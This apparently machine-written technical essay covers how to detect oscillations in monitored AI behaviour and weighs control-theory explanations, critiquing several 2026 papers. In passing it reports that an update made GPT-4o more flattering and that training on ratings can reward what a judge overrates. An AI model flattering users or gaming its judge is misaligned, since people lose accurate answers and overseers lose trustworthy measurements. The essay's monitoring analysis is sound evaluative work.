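Protecting the tail can also make a system much less useful. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) point out that a program for finding tumours in medical images could avoid missing any by marking every pixel, but its output would be worthless. They found that earlier versions of quantile risk control overestimated the risk, which made systems too cautious. In an image-labelling test with a limit on the tail average, one of the best earlier methods gave about 6.8 labels per picture, while theirs met the limit with 3.3. At least half of the extra caution therefore came from the statistics rather than the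 limit, and better methods can remove it.

Tuning for the tail can still make the mean worse. When Snell and colleagues tuned their photograph system for the tail average instead of the mean, the guaranteed tail average improved by 4%, from 0.472 to 0.453, but the guaranteed mean got 22% worse, from 0.088 to 0.107. That trade might be worthwhile for a medical system but not for sorting holiday photographs.

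A developer can use different measures for different decisions. Zollo and colleagues first discarded every system prompt that might break the toxicity limit, then chose the one with the best average helpfulness from the rest. The mean was therefore used only to rank systems whose worst results were already acceptable. The developer has to set the limit before seeing the results, because afterwards they can usually find a tail level at which their preferred system passes.

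## How can a repeated swing be detected in monitoring data?

Finding a repeated swing requires tests that use the order of results. An evaluator can work in five steps:

1. Keep the test questions and the judge (the person or program that grades the answers) the same throughout.
2. Record every result with its date and time.
3. Plot the results in order, without smoothing them.
4. Work out how much they would vary by chance, and subtract that.
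5. Test whether the remaining variation has a pattern in time.

### Keeping the measurement still

A change in users can look like a change in the system. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of office questions and 8% of medical questions. If medical questions make up a third of its traffic one month and two-thirds the next, its failure rate rises from 4% to 6%. If the mix then changes back, the rate returns to 4%, which produces a swing even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Testing the chatbot on a fixed set of questions removes this effect. But a fixed set becomes less representative of what people ask over time, so the evaluator should also grade a random sample of real conversations. If only the real conversations show a swing, a change in users is the likely cause.

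Many evaluators use a language model as a judge to grade answers, and it can also cause a false swing if its provider changes it. A judge that becomes stricter for a month and then more lenient again produces a dip and a recovery in the scores. To check for this, the evaluator can store a few hundred old answers and have the judge regrade them every week. Those answers never change, so any movement in their grades comes from the judge.

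Cummins-Mburu and colleagues avoid the problem in GardenBench by accepting only answers that exactly match a stored one. They also keep their questions private so developers can't train on them. In a trial run in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores seemed to fall within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model. A dated list of such announcements helps an evaluator explain sudden changes in scores.

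### Subtracting chance

If a system fails on 5% of cases and an evaluator draws 400 new cases each week, the weekly rate has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. With 10,000 cases, it is about 0.2 points. Suppose the weekly rates from 400-case samples have a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 26 weeks. Their variance is 2.25, of which sampling accounts for about 1.19. The remaining 1.06 corresponds to movement of about one point either way. Sampling alone would produce a variance above 1.8 only about one time in 20, so this movement is probably real.

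If the evaluator asks the same 400 questions every week, the formula overstates the chance variation, because differences between questions no longer contribute to it. Subtracting this overestimate could hide a real swing. Running the whole test several times on one day gives a better estimate. Repeated runs would help with GardenBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and 72% on about a hundred tests. One changed answer is worth roughly one point, which is enough to swap their order.

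The same subtraction casts doubt on the daily rhythm in GPT-4o. In Tschisgale and Wulff's data, single grades had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten should have a standard deviation of 0.260/√10, or 0.082, even if nothing changed over time. Tschisgale and Wulff list the strength of six cycles and attribute 20.3% of the variance in the averages to them. If that share covers only those six, the averages had a standard deviation of about 0.083. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves almost nothing. The remainder is uncertain by about 5% of the total variance in either direction, so a weak rhythm could still exist.

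### Tests for drift, jumps and cycles

*Autocorrelation* is the correlation between a series and the same series shifted by some number of steps, called the *lag*. System C, which alternates between 40 and 60, has an autocorrelation of −0.96 at a lag of one week and +0.92 at two weeks. System D, which has thirteen 40s and then thirteen 60s, has an autocorrelation of +0.88 at one week, and it declines slowly as the lag grows. In general, a cycle makes the autocorrelation rise and fall with the same period, while drift or a lasting jump keeps it positive over many short lags. For 26 weekly results in random order, the autocorrelation at any one lag should usually be between about −0.38 and +0.38.

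Sampling noise weakens the signal. Suppose a failure rate alternates weekly between 4% and 6%. With 10,000 new cases a week, the expected autocorrelation at a lag of one week is −0.92, which is easy to detect. With 400 cases a week it is −0.44, only just outside the range expected from randomly ordered results, so half a year of data would often miss the swing. Two years of data at 400 cases a week would narrow that range to about ±0.19 and probably reveal the swing.

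A *frequency spectrum* shows how much of the variance belongs to cycles of each length. A regular cycle produces a peak, while drift and jumps add variance mainly at the lowest frequencies. A feedback loop can also turn random disturbances into irregular waves, called filtered noise, which produce a broad hump.

Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled their series 1,000 times, keeping the values but destroying their order, to test which peaks were real. They counted a peak as significant if it was higher than 95% of the shuffled series at the same frequency. But their spectrum has about 87 frequencies, so a series with no pattern should pass this test at about four of them. They found six significant peaks. If the frequencies were independent, chance would produce six or more about a quarter of the time.

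The peaks at 21.0 hours and 7.3 days count in the study's favour because they are close to what a daily rhythm that changes over the week should produce. A stricter test would compare the highest peak in the real series with the highest peak anywhere in each shuffled series. The study is the best evidence of a regular swing in a commercial model, but it is only suggestive until someone repeats the experiment.

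A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up deviations after subtracting an allowance, and starts again from zero whenever the total would be negative:

new total = old total + deviation − allowance, or zero if that would be negative

A second total does the same for deviations below the target. Suppose a failure rate rises from its target of 5% to 7% and stays there. With an allowance of one percentage point, the upward total grows by one each week and passes an alarm level of 5 in the sixth week. The chart detects small, lasting changes well but misses fast swings. With an allowance of 5, for example, system C's upward total keeps alternating between 0 and 5.

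Grosfils and Kinnaert (2002), in *Tuning Issues in Loop Monitoring*, avoid this problem by calculating the variance within successive stretches of data and running the same test on the resulting series of variances. If system A, which scores 50 every week, began to behave like C, its mean would stay at 50 but its variance over four weeks would jump from 0 to 100. They also run each test over short, medium and long stretches, because short ones detect large, brief faults and long ones small, lasting faults.

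The standard formulas assume that results are independent and follow a bell curve. In Grosfils and Kinnaert's data from industrial temperature, level and pressure controls, the results were never independent, and only 7 of the 24 sets they tested for a bell curve passed. They kept the formulas but chose cautious alarm levels, aiming for at least a week between false alarms. Ten test series from normal operation then produced no false alarms.

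*Change-point tests* look for a time at which the distribution of results changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, when monitoring language models as they run, a higher alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms but detects changes later.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applied a change test to 53 online model services. It collected 50 reference answers to each of a few chosen prompts, then took three new answers every 24 hours for 23 days. One detected change matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected users of one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Checking hourly would cost about $0.52 per service per year. Three short answers are enough to show that a model has changed, but they are far too few to measure a failure rate.

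| Method | Drift | Lasting jump | Repeated cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | Positive at short lags, fading slowly | Much the same as drift | Rises and falls with the cycle's period |
| Spectrum | Power at the slowest frequencies | Mostly at slow frequencies | A peak at the cycle's frequency |
| CUSUM | An alarm once the drift has built up | A fairly quick alarm | Misses fast cycles; slow ones cause alternating high and low alarms |
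| Change-point test | One or more changes at rather arbitrary dates | Estimates the date well | May report a change every half-cycle |

### A detector from the paper industry

Factories may have hundreds of control loops and few people to watch them. *A Control-Loop Performance Monitor* (Hägglund, 1995) describes an automatic detector for swings in such loops. The detector adds up the absolute deviations from the target between one crossing and the next. This total stays low for small random movements, because they cross the target often, but grows large during a real swing. It raises an alarm when it counts too many large totals.

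The smallest swing worth detecting sets the limit above which a total counts as large. A sine wave around the target with amplitude *a* and a period of *T* weeks accumulates an error of *aT*/π between one crossing of the target and the next. For the moderation tool, an amplitude of 5 reports and a period of six weeks give a limit of 9.5. The table applies this limit to an invented series of weekly deviations. The last row is complete because the count crosses the target again in week 13.

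| Weeks | Deviations | Accumulated error | Large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 8, 12, 1 | 21 | Yes |
| 4–6 | −9, −11, −2 | 22 | Yes |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 8 | −1 | 1 | No |
| 9–10 | 10, 9 | 19 | Yes |
| 11–12 | −8, −12 | 20 | Yes |

The mean deviation over the twelve weeks is about −0.1, but there are four large swings. These aren't yet enough for an alarm, because the version in Hägglund, *Industrial Applications of Automatic Performance Monitoring Tools*, requires the count to exceed 10. Older swings gradually count for less. A steady six-week swing would raise the alarm in week 34, when the eleventh large total is complete.

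In one paper mill, a loop that controlled pulp concentration had been oscillating for a long time without the operators noticing, because they saw only a coarse bar display. The detector raised an alarm after about three minutes of data. At another mill, it monitored more than 91% of the loops in the carton-board plant, and its results went into a "top-ten list" of the worst loops for the maintenance staff.

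Hägglund (1992), in *Disturbance Supervision in Feedback Loops*, also explains how to look for the cause of a swing. The operator first switches off the automatic correction, as the moderation company could do by leaving its threshold alone. If the swing stops, the most common cause is a sticky valve. Operators often blame bad tuning instead and weaken the controller, which slows the swing but doesn't remove it. An AI developer could make the same mistake by softening corrections when the real cause is an adjustment that moves only in large steps.

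AI evaluation data would require several changes to the detector:

- **The centre line.** Hägglund assumes integral correction, which makes the average deviation zero. A refusal rate that swings between 52% and 60% never crosses a target of 50%, so the detector would miss it. Subtracting the series' own average fixes this, but the evaluator must then report separately that the average is off target.
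- **The time scale.** Hägglund takes it from the controller's settings, which most AI evaluations don't have. Grosfils and Kinnaert let the operator enter the smallest swing and the shortest and longest periods of interest. Their version caught a slow industrial swing that the original settings would have missed.
- **Noise.** ABB (2007), an engineering company, warns that noise adds extra crossings. If a week of −1 interrupts a run of high weeks, the detector splits one large swing into smaller pieces. Ignoring crossings smaller than the sampling error would help.
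- **The count.** Ten swings take seconds or minutes in many factory loops but more than half a year in weekly AI data, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. A lower count would give earlier alarms and more false ones.

The detector also doesn't test whether swings are regular. System B, with its 40s and 60s in random order, has no pattern in time, but it would usually set off the alarm because it crosses the target about 13 times in half a year and accumulates a deviation of at least 10 each time. The evaluator can check for a pattern by shuffling the recorded series many times and seeing how often the shuffled versions contain as many large swings. Thornhill and Hägglund later extended the detector to recorded data and described patterns that hint at a swing's cause.

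### Bursts after a change

Some systems break their limits mainly just after conditions change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses three measures that a long-run average would conceal:

- *Peak rolling violation rate* is the highest share of violations in any 1,000 consecutive steps.
- *Early violation rate* is the share in the first 1,000 steps after a change, averaged over all changes.
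- *Late violation rate* is the share between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change, averaged in the same way.

In the experiment, a simulated car learned to merge into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness kept switching. The method forecasts how much the traffic is about to change and compares this with changes the car has safely recovered from before. If the forecast change is too large, the method can penalise risky actions during training, use a *shield* to replace them with safer ones, or do both. Each version ran ten times for 20,000 steps.

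| Version | Early | Peak | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.90% | 8.40% | 6.98% |
| Penalty only | 5.60% | 4.15% | 5.98% |
| Shield only | 5.10% | 3.35% | 3.08% |
| Both | 4.40% | 5.35% | 4.02% |

These numbers can't all be right under the paper's definitions. Each early window is itself a stretch of 1,000 steps, so the average early rate can't exceed the peak rate. But the early rate is higher for the penalty alone (5.60%, against a peak of 4.15%) and for the shield alone (5.10%, against a peak of 3.35%). The peak figures may come from different runs or a different window length.

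The early and late windows also don't isolate recovery from a change. The traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so a window of 1,000 steps contained about 500 further switches. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows contain further switches. The unprotected car's early and late rates are almost identical, which is expected if both windows sample the same mixture of traffic. The 95% intervals for the early rates of the shield (±1.18 points) and the combined version (±1.03 points) overlap. The paper doesn't fully report how well the cars did their task.

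The measures are still useful when changes are far apart. For example, a developer could compare the worst week after each model update with the weeks a month later. The peak tends to be higher when more windows are searched, so the series being compared should be the same length.

Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, proposes a test for *policy oscillation*, in which a robot keeps switching between routes. The test is met when, within a sliding time window, the robot switches between types of route more often than a threshold allows, the switches follow changes in its internal priorities (such as how much weight it gives to risk) rather than changes in the map, and it makes little progress.

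There is very little evidence for this test. Howard's only experiment is a simple simulation on a 10 × 10 grid, in which an agent persistently avoids places where it once found poison. Howard describes the setting as too predictable to produce all the faults in his catalogue. He gives no measured rate of policy oscillation and no tested threshold. But the second condition is a sensible addition for AI products, because a developer who records every change to a chatbot's instructions and filters can check whether its behaviour changes when they do.

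### Schedules that hide a cycle

The series from the delayed feedback loop runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeats every six weeks. An evaluator who measures every third week, starting in week 3, will record 0 every time. Starting in week 1 instead gives 1, −1, 1, −1, which shows the full swing. A six-week average is 0 whatever the starting week.

Some testing schedules make a cycle appear at the wrong speed, an effect called *aliasing*. If a system follows a seven-day cycle and an evaluator tests it every six days, each reading falls one day earlier in the cycle than the last. The readings take 42 days to go through the whole cycle, so the plot shows a 42-day wave instead of the real seven-day one.

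GardenBench runs at 2 a.m. every day, so it can't reveal a daily rhythm. Its top three models were tested less often than daily to save money, which leaves few readings in two weeks. Tschisgale and Wulff measured every three hours, so they could detect only cycles of six hours or longer. They recommend covering at least one whole week with evenly spaced readings, hourly if possible, and several repeats each time. That works for estimating the average, but proving that a weekly cycle exists takes several weeks. Adding some readings at random times helps reveal cycles that match the schedule.

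### Too many alarms, or too few

If a company tracks 20 independent measures and tests each one weekly with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in any week is 64%, and the company should expect about 52 false alarms a year. Searching many cycle lengths or user groups also multiplies the false alarms. Lowering each test's false-alarm rate to 0.25% keeps the weekly chance of any false alarm, called the *family-wise* rate, below 5%, but the tests then miss more real swings. A company can instead name a few important measures in advance and treat an alarm on any other measure as a reason to collect new data. If the swing is real, it should continue in the new data with the same period.

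A monitor that strictly limits false alarms can miss most real changes. In one test in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), detectors with a family-wise false-alarm rate of 5% caught at most 6.7% of the switches. The paper attributes the difficulty mainly to the reference period, the early stretch of data that defines normal behaviour. Performance had begun to decline at the first turn of the conversation, before any reference period could start, so the decline became part of what counted as normal. Another monitor in the paper needed 40 turns before it could raise an alarm, but the first planned change came at turn 34. A swing causes a similar problem if the reference period covers only its high half, because the low half then looks like a lasting fall. The reference period should therefore cover several complete cycles of the slowest swing the evaluator wants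 to detect.

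## Where does the comparison with control theory hold, and where does it fail?

Monitoring can show that a refusal rate swings with a steady period, but not why. Control theory offers one explanation, which is that a feedback loop corrects the rate too strongly or too late. This explains an AI system's behaviour only if the system roughly meets five conditions:

- Someone can measure the output as a number.
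- The target stays still long enough for corrections to reach it.
- Each correction pushes in a known direction, by roughly a known amount.
- The designer knows how long a correction takes to work.
- The same correction has much the same effect each time.

The last condition is about how the system responds to adjustments. The moderation tool's count can still change every week, as long as raising the threshold by one point always removes about the same number of reports.

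### Four loops compared

| Condition | Learned penalty in training | Adaptive threshold | Agent revising its own work | Developer retuning a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Cost, exact in a simulator | Hits and misses, exact once the answer arrives | Often another model's opinion | Complaints, ratings and test scores |
| Target | Fixed limit | Fixed miss rate | Fixed score, if there is one | Often unstated, and it moves |
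| Effect of a correction | Known direction; size depends on the reward's scale | Known direction; size depends on the data | Direction may vary | Often clear only after release |
| Timing | Every update | Every case | Every round | Days to months |
| Same response each time | Roughly, within one run | No | Changes as the conversation grows | No, because new models replace old ones |

The comparison holds best for the learned penalty. A robot's behaviour meets the last condition even though it changes throughout training, because it changes by a rule that the designers wrote. An engineer can therefore include the behaviour in the equations, as Platt and Barr did. The comparison is weaker when a learned model scores a language model's harm, because the loop then controls the score and not the harm itself.

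Control theory explains the long-run average of a system with an adaptive threshold better than it explains the swings. The direction of a correction's effect is certain, because widening a range can't turn a hit into a miss, but the size of the effect changes with the data. Any prediction about the swings depends on that size, but the guarantee about the long-run average doesn't.

Chatbot developers meet almost none of the conditions. OpenAI, for example, found out only after release that its April 2025 update had made GPT-4o more flattering.

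### An auditor built as a control loop

*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) builds a control loop around a model that revises its own work. One language model solves a problem, showing its reasoning. A second model, the auditor, never sees the right answer. It scores the reasoning from 0 to 1 on its logic, evidence, whether it considers alternatives, and whether it supports the kind of causal claim it makes. If the score is below a target of 0.8, the auditor criticises the reasoning and the first model tries again, for up to five rounds. The design includes a PID controller, with the same three parts that Stooke and colleagues gave the safety penalty. The controller turns shortfalls in the score into a correction signal that sets how combative the prompts are.

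Chang and Geng offer a proof that, with small enough gains, the signal stays bounded and the combativeness setting doesn't oscillate. The proof doesn't cover the quality of the answers, and it has gaps. The setting decays by a constant factor each round. If that factor is 0.9, the proof needs a weighted sum of the gains to be at most 0.1, but the stated condition allows anything below 1.11. The proof also assumes that the setting moves by the size of the correction. In the published algorithm, the correction only determines whether to intervene, and the setting then rises by a fixed step or decays. That is closer to on-off control, which can swing while staying within bounds. The experiments can't show whether the setting oscillates, because runs averaged two rounds or fewer, too few for a cycle to appear.

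The experiments are more useful as evidence about the direction of a correction. In one, a user suggested a wrong answer to each arithmetic problem, and a firm auditor then raised accuracy for all six models tested, by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points. The direction is plausible, but the size is doubtful because those gains imply about 124 extra right answers, while the paper's count of changed answers shows 46 corrected and 32 made wrong, a net gain of 14.

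On questions about cause and effect, a firm tone raised accuracy by 5.3 points for both Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but lowered it by 2.7 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these figures are close to multiples of 1/226, which suggests that the test set was much smaller than the stated 1,000 questions. If so, chance could explain most of the differences.

The measured effect of criticism also depends on the judge. When GPT-4o graded Claude's answers to the causal questions, criticism seemed to add a net 30 right answers. When the stronger GPT-5.2 graded the same answers, criticism seemed to remove a net 11. A designer who can't tell whether a correction helps doesn't know whether the loop's gain is positive or negative. In the simple loop without delay, a negative gain makes the deviation keep growing without ever crossing the target. A gain of −0.2, for example,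 turns a deviation of 10 into 12 and then 14.4.

On another 51 causal questions, no kind of criticism corrected the models' answers. The models gave orderly reasoning for a wrong answer, and an auditor that checks only whether the reasoning supports the answer can't detect this error. Changing the gain would not help, because the feedback loop receives no signal that the answer is wrong.

### Borrowed terms and borrowed results

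*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, February 2026) makes the broadest case for the comparison. The review describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a control loop in which the language model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. It also treats a model writing text as a system that changes at random from one word fragment to the next, with prompts as the inputs that steer it.

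These descriptions of a model don't predict when its behaviour will swing. Nosrati and colleagues acknowledge that most methods for controlling generated text are heuristic and have no formal guarantees. They also use some terms loosely. For example, they classify *activation engineering* as state-feedback control. This method adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal values to change its style, but their formula fixes both the pattern and its strength beforehand. Unless something adjusts that strength in response to the results, there is no feedback and so no correction that could overshoot.

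Much of the review concerns language models that design controllers for machines. One system, ControlAgent, succeeded on up to 100% of simple, stable design problems. This shows that language models can do some control engineering, but it isn't evidence that they behave like the machines engineers control.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a September survey, consider a narrower case in which a language model supervises an ordinary controller. Suppose a model chooses the temperature of a building every ten minutes and a thermostat does the rest. Du and Chan match each weakness of the model to a problem that engineers already know how to analyse:

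- The time the model takes to answer is a delay.
- A failed call is a lost signal, and the thermostat keeps the last temperature it received.
- The limited set of values the model can write is a rounding error.
- A *hallucination*, a confident but wrong answer, is a disturbance of limited size.

The first three matches are convincing because an engineer can measure the delays, failures and rounding. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which has the least support. Du and Chan reason that if the thermostat's loop is stable and small errors in its settings have small effects, then limited errors by the model will cause limited errors in the room's temperature. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", and later acknowledge that nobody can yet put a general limit on a language model's errors.

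Limiting how often the model is wrong wouldn't be enough, because it could output a sensible temperature 99% of the time and 200 degrees the other 1%. Du and Chan recommend a filter between the model and the machine. If the thermostat accepts only 16 to 24 degrees, and the right setting is in that range, the error can't exceed 8 degrees. The filter limits the size of the swings but doesn't prevent them, since the model could still alternate between 16 and 24 forever.

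Du and Chan report almost no stability proofs for control loops that include a language model. The guarantees that remain are strongest where engineers check the model's code before using it, and weakest where the model sends commands directly to a robot's motors.

### A budget for stability

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, March 2026) comes closest to a theorem. Its framework covers AI agents that operate a physical system and can change the controller while it runs. An agent might adjust the controller's settings, switch to another controller, reorganise the steps of the process or rewrite its goals. Kinds of change that are safe individually can still destabilise the system when combined.

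They start from the rate at which deviations would die out if the agent changed nothing. Every kind of change uses up part of that rate, and what remains must be positive:

decay rate > adaptation + goal revision + delay + switching + reorganisation

The switching term is ln ν / τ, where ν (nu) is the largest factor by which one switch can enlarge the deviation, as measured in the proof, and τ (tau) is the average time between switches. In the paper's example, the decay rate is 0.609 per second and ν is 2.2. If nothing else offsets the decay, switches must be at least ln 2.2 / 0.609, about 1.3 seconds, apart on average. Faster adaptation or longer delays offset more of the decay, so the agent has to switch less often.

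The table shows their two simulated runs. Each switch also counts as a reorganisation, and nothing revises the goals.

| Term | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Adaptation | −0.120 | −2.800 |
| Delay | −0.075 | −0.500 |
| Switching | −0.197 | −1.971 |
| Remainder | +0.217 | −4.662 |

Eslami and Yu prove that deviations die out if the remainder is positive and every term has a known limit. They acknowledge that such limits may be hard to verify for language models. Under the theorem, a system with a negative remainder may still be stable, but they call a negative remainder a reliable early sign of instability. These two runs are too few to support that claim. In the equations as printed, the adapting parameter also has no effect on the system's state, so the largest term subtracted in the unstable run can't have caused the instability.

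A separate set of simulations tested the effect of delay. The theory predicted that, without delay, the system would be stable if switches were more than 1.30 seconds apart. The main text reports the observed boundary near 1.2 seconds, which is consistent with this prediction. A figure caption gives it as near 1.35, which is not, because the system would then be unstable just above 1.30 seconds. Adding delay moved the boundary towards slower switching, as predicted. These simulations do test the theory, but on a two-variable system with no language model, and they tested only whether deviations grow without limit, not the size or period of a swing.

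### Objections and replies

Chang and Geng concede that language-model agents are not linear (doubling a correction doubles its effect) or time-invariant (the same correction has the same effect whenever it is applied), but say their loop worked anyway. However, their main experiments varied the auditor's tone and the judge, not the controller's gains, so a simple rule to criticise any answer that scored below 0.8 might have done as well.

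A better reply is that few real machines are linear, and control engineers have methods for those that aren't. *Robust control* is designed to work for every system within a stated range. An *adaptive* controller learns how the system responds while running it. Engineers using *nonlinear* methods often look for a quantity, similar to energy, that must keep falling until the system settles.

All of these methods make assumptions. Eslami and Yu point out that the standard proofs work only if adaptation is slow, switches are far enough apart, and each reorganisation causes only a limited jump. Ho's limit on the largest deviation holds only if the system's response stays constant. Control theory can still apply to nonlinear systems, but anyone who claims one of its guarantees for an AI system has to check that the guarantee's assumptions hold for that system.

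A second objection is that a new release replaces the system the developer was correcting. Engineers also work with machines that switch between modes, but their proofs usually assume that the designer knows the modes, that each mode is stable by itself, and that a switch can't enlarge the deviation by more than a known factor. A developer can't guarantee any of this for a model it hasn't trained yet. The comparison is more reasonable within the life of one version, when only the system prompt or a filter changes.

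The comparison with control theory can still hold when the target changes, since an autopilot routinely follows a changing course. But the autopilot's course is recorded, and without that record nobody could tell a poor correction from a change of plan. If xAI had written down a numerical target for Grok's political answers on each date, an outsider could calculate the deviations, but Musk's public objections don't supply such numbers.

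Behaviour also has many dimensions, and a correction to one can move another. Suppose one team at a company corrects excessive refusals and another corrects preachiness, each with a gain of 1.2. Either loop would settle on its own, but each correction also lowers the other measure by three-quarters as much. If both measures start 10 points too high, each falls by 12 because of its own team and by 9 because of the other, and ends at −11. The next values are 12.1 and −13.3, so the swings grow even though neither team has made a mistake visible in its own data.

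Engineers can design controllers for many linked measures, but they need to know how much each correction moves each measure. Similarly, Eslami and Yu argue that agents controlling different parts of one system generally can't check the shared stability budget alone, so they need to coordinate or have a supervisor.

The comparison is harder to defend when developers use *proxies*, measures that stand in for what they care about. Integral correction brings the reading to its target even if the reading is wrong. If a judge scores a chatbot's warmth 5 points too low, the loop will settle with the chatbot 5 points too warm and a recorded deviation of zero. Engineers calibrate a sensor against a trusted standard, and a panel of people could serve as the standard for warmth. But training can also increase the error by rewarding whatever the judge overrates. Something like this probably happened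 when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up ratings.

Finally, users adapt. People may rephrase requests that a chatbot refuses, and spammers may learn to stay just below a moderation threshold. The effect of a correction then fades, as if a second loop with a different target were working against the first. Slow adaptation resembles drift, which integral correction can follow, but fast or hostile adaptation is harder to handle. Ho's guarantee covers only an adversary whose pushes have a known maximum size, and the long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference still allows long streaks of misses.

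### Tests that the comparison could fail

If a loop causes a swing by correcting too strongly or too late, changing the loop should change the swing by a predictable amount. The prediction is especially clear for delay. In the simple weekly loop, a swing that neither grows nor shrinks has a period of two weeks with no delay, six weeks with a one-week delay and ten weeks with a two-week delay. A rhythm caused by users who behave differently at weekends would keep its seven-day period whatever the delay.

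The effect of changing the gain depends on the kind of loop, so a prediction about it is less likely to come true by luck. With one week of delay, cutting the gain from 1 to 0.5 should lengthen the cycle from six weeks to eight and shrink the swing by about 29% a week. In the circular model of a learned penalty, slowing the multiplier to a quarter of its speed should make the swings in cost twice as long and twice as large. Added damping should shrink the swings in either loop. The tester should write down the expected numbers beforehand, because almost any result can seem to be explained by overcorrection afterwards. If gentler corrections make the swing slower but no smaller, that would suggest something like the sticky valves Hägglund found in factories.

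Learned penalties have passed tests of this kind. In experiments by Stooke and colleagues and by Müller and colleagues, changing the multiplier's rule altered or damped the swings as the theory predicts. Both sets of experiments used simulated tasks, not the training of a large language model.

Gibbs and Candès warn that larger steps in an adaptive threshold can cause oscillation, but Angelopoulos and colleagues used larger steps to prevent it. Both are consistent with control theory, because a feedback loop with small steps lets outside changes through and one with large steps can create swings of its own. A stricter test of the comparison would be to use control theory to predict the step size at which one problem gives way to the other.

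RAudit hasn't passed such a test. The paraphrasing experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues passed a related test, because changing the loop changed the length of the cycle. But that loop has no target, so the result doesn't support an explanation based on overcorrection.

Nobody has tested the product histories in this way, and outsiders can't, because they don't control the corrections. A developer could give one random group of users the full correction and another group half of it, while keeping the model, the target and the measurement the same for several rounds. If overcorrection is the cause, the full correction should overshoot, and the half correction should land closer to the target or stop short of it. If both groups swing alike, something else is causing the swings. Several rounds might take longer than a model stays in service, but even one would give an estimate of the gain by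 showing how far the full correction moved the behaviour compared with the deviation that prompted it.
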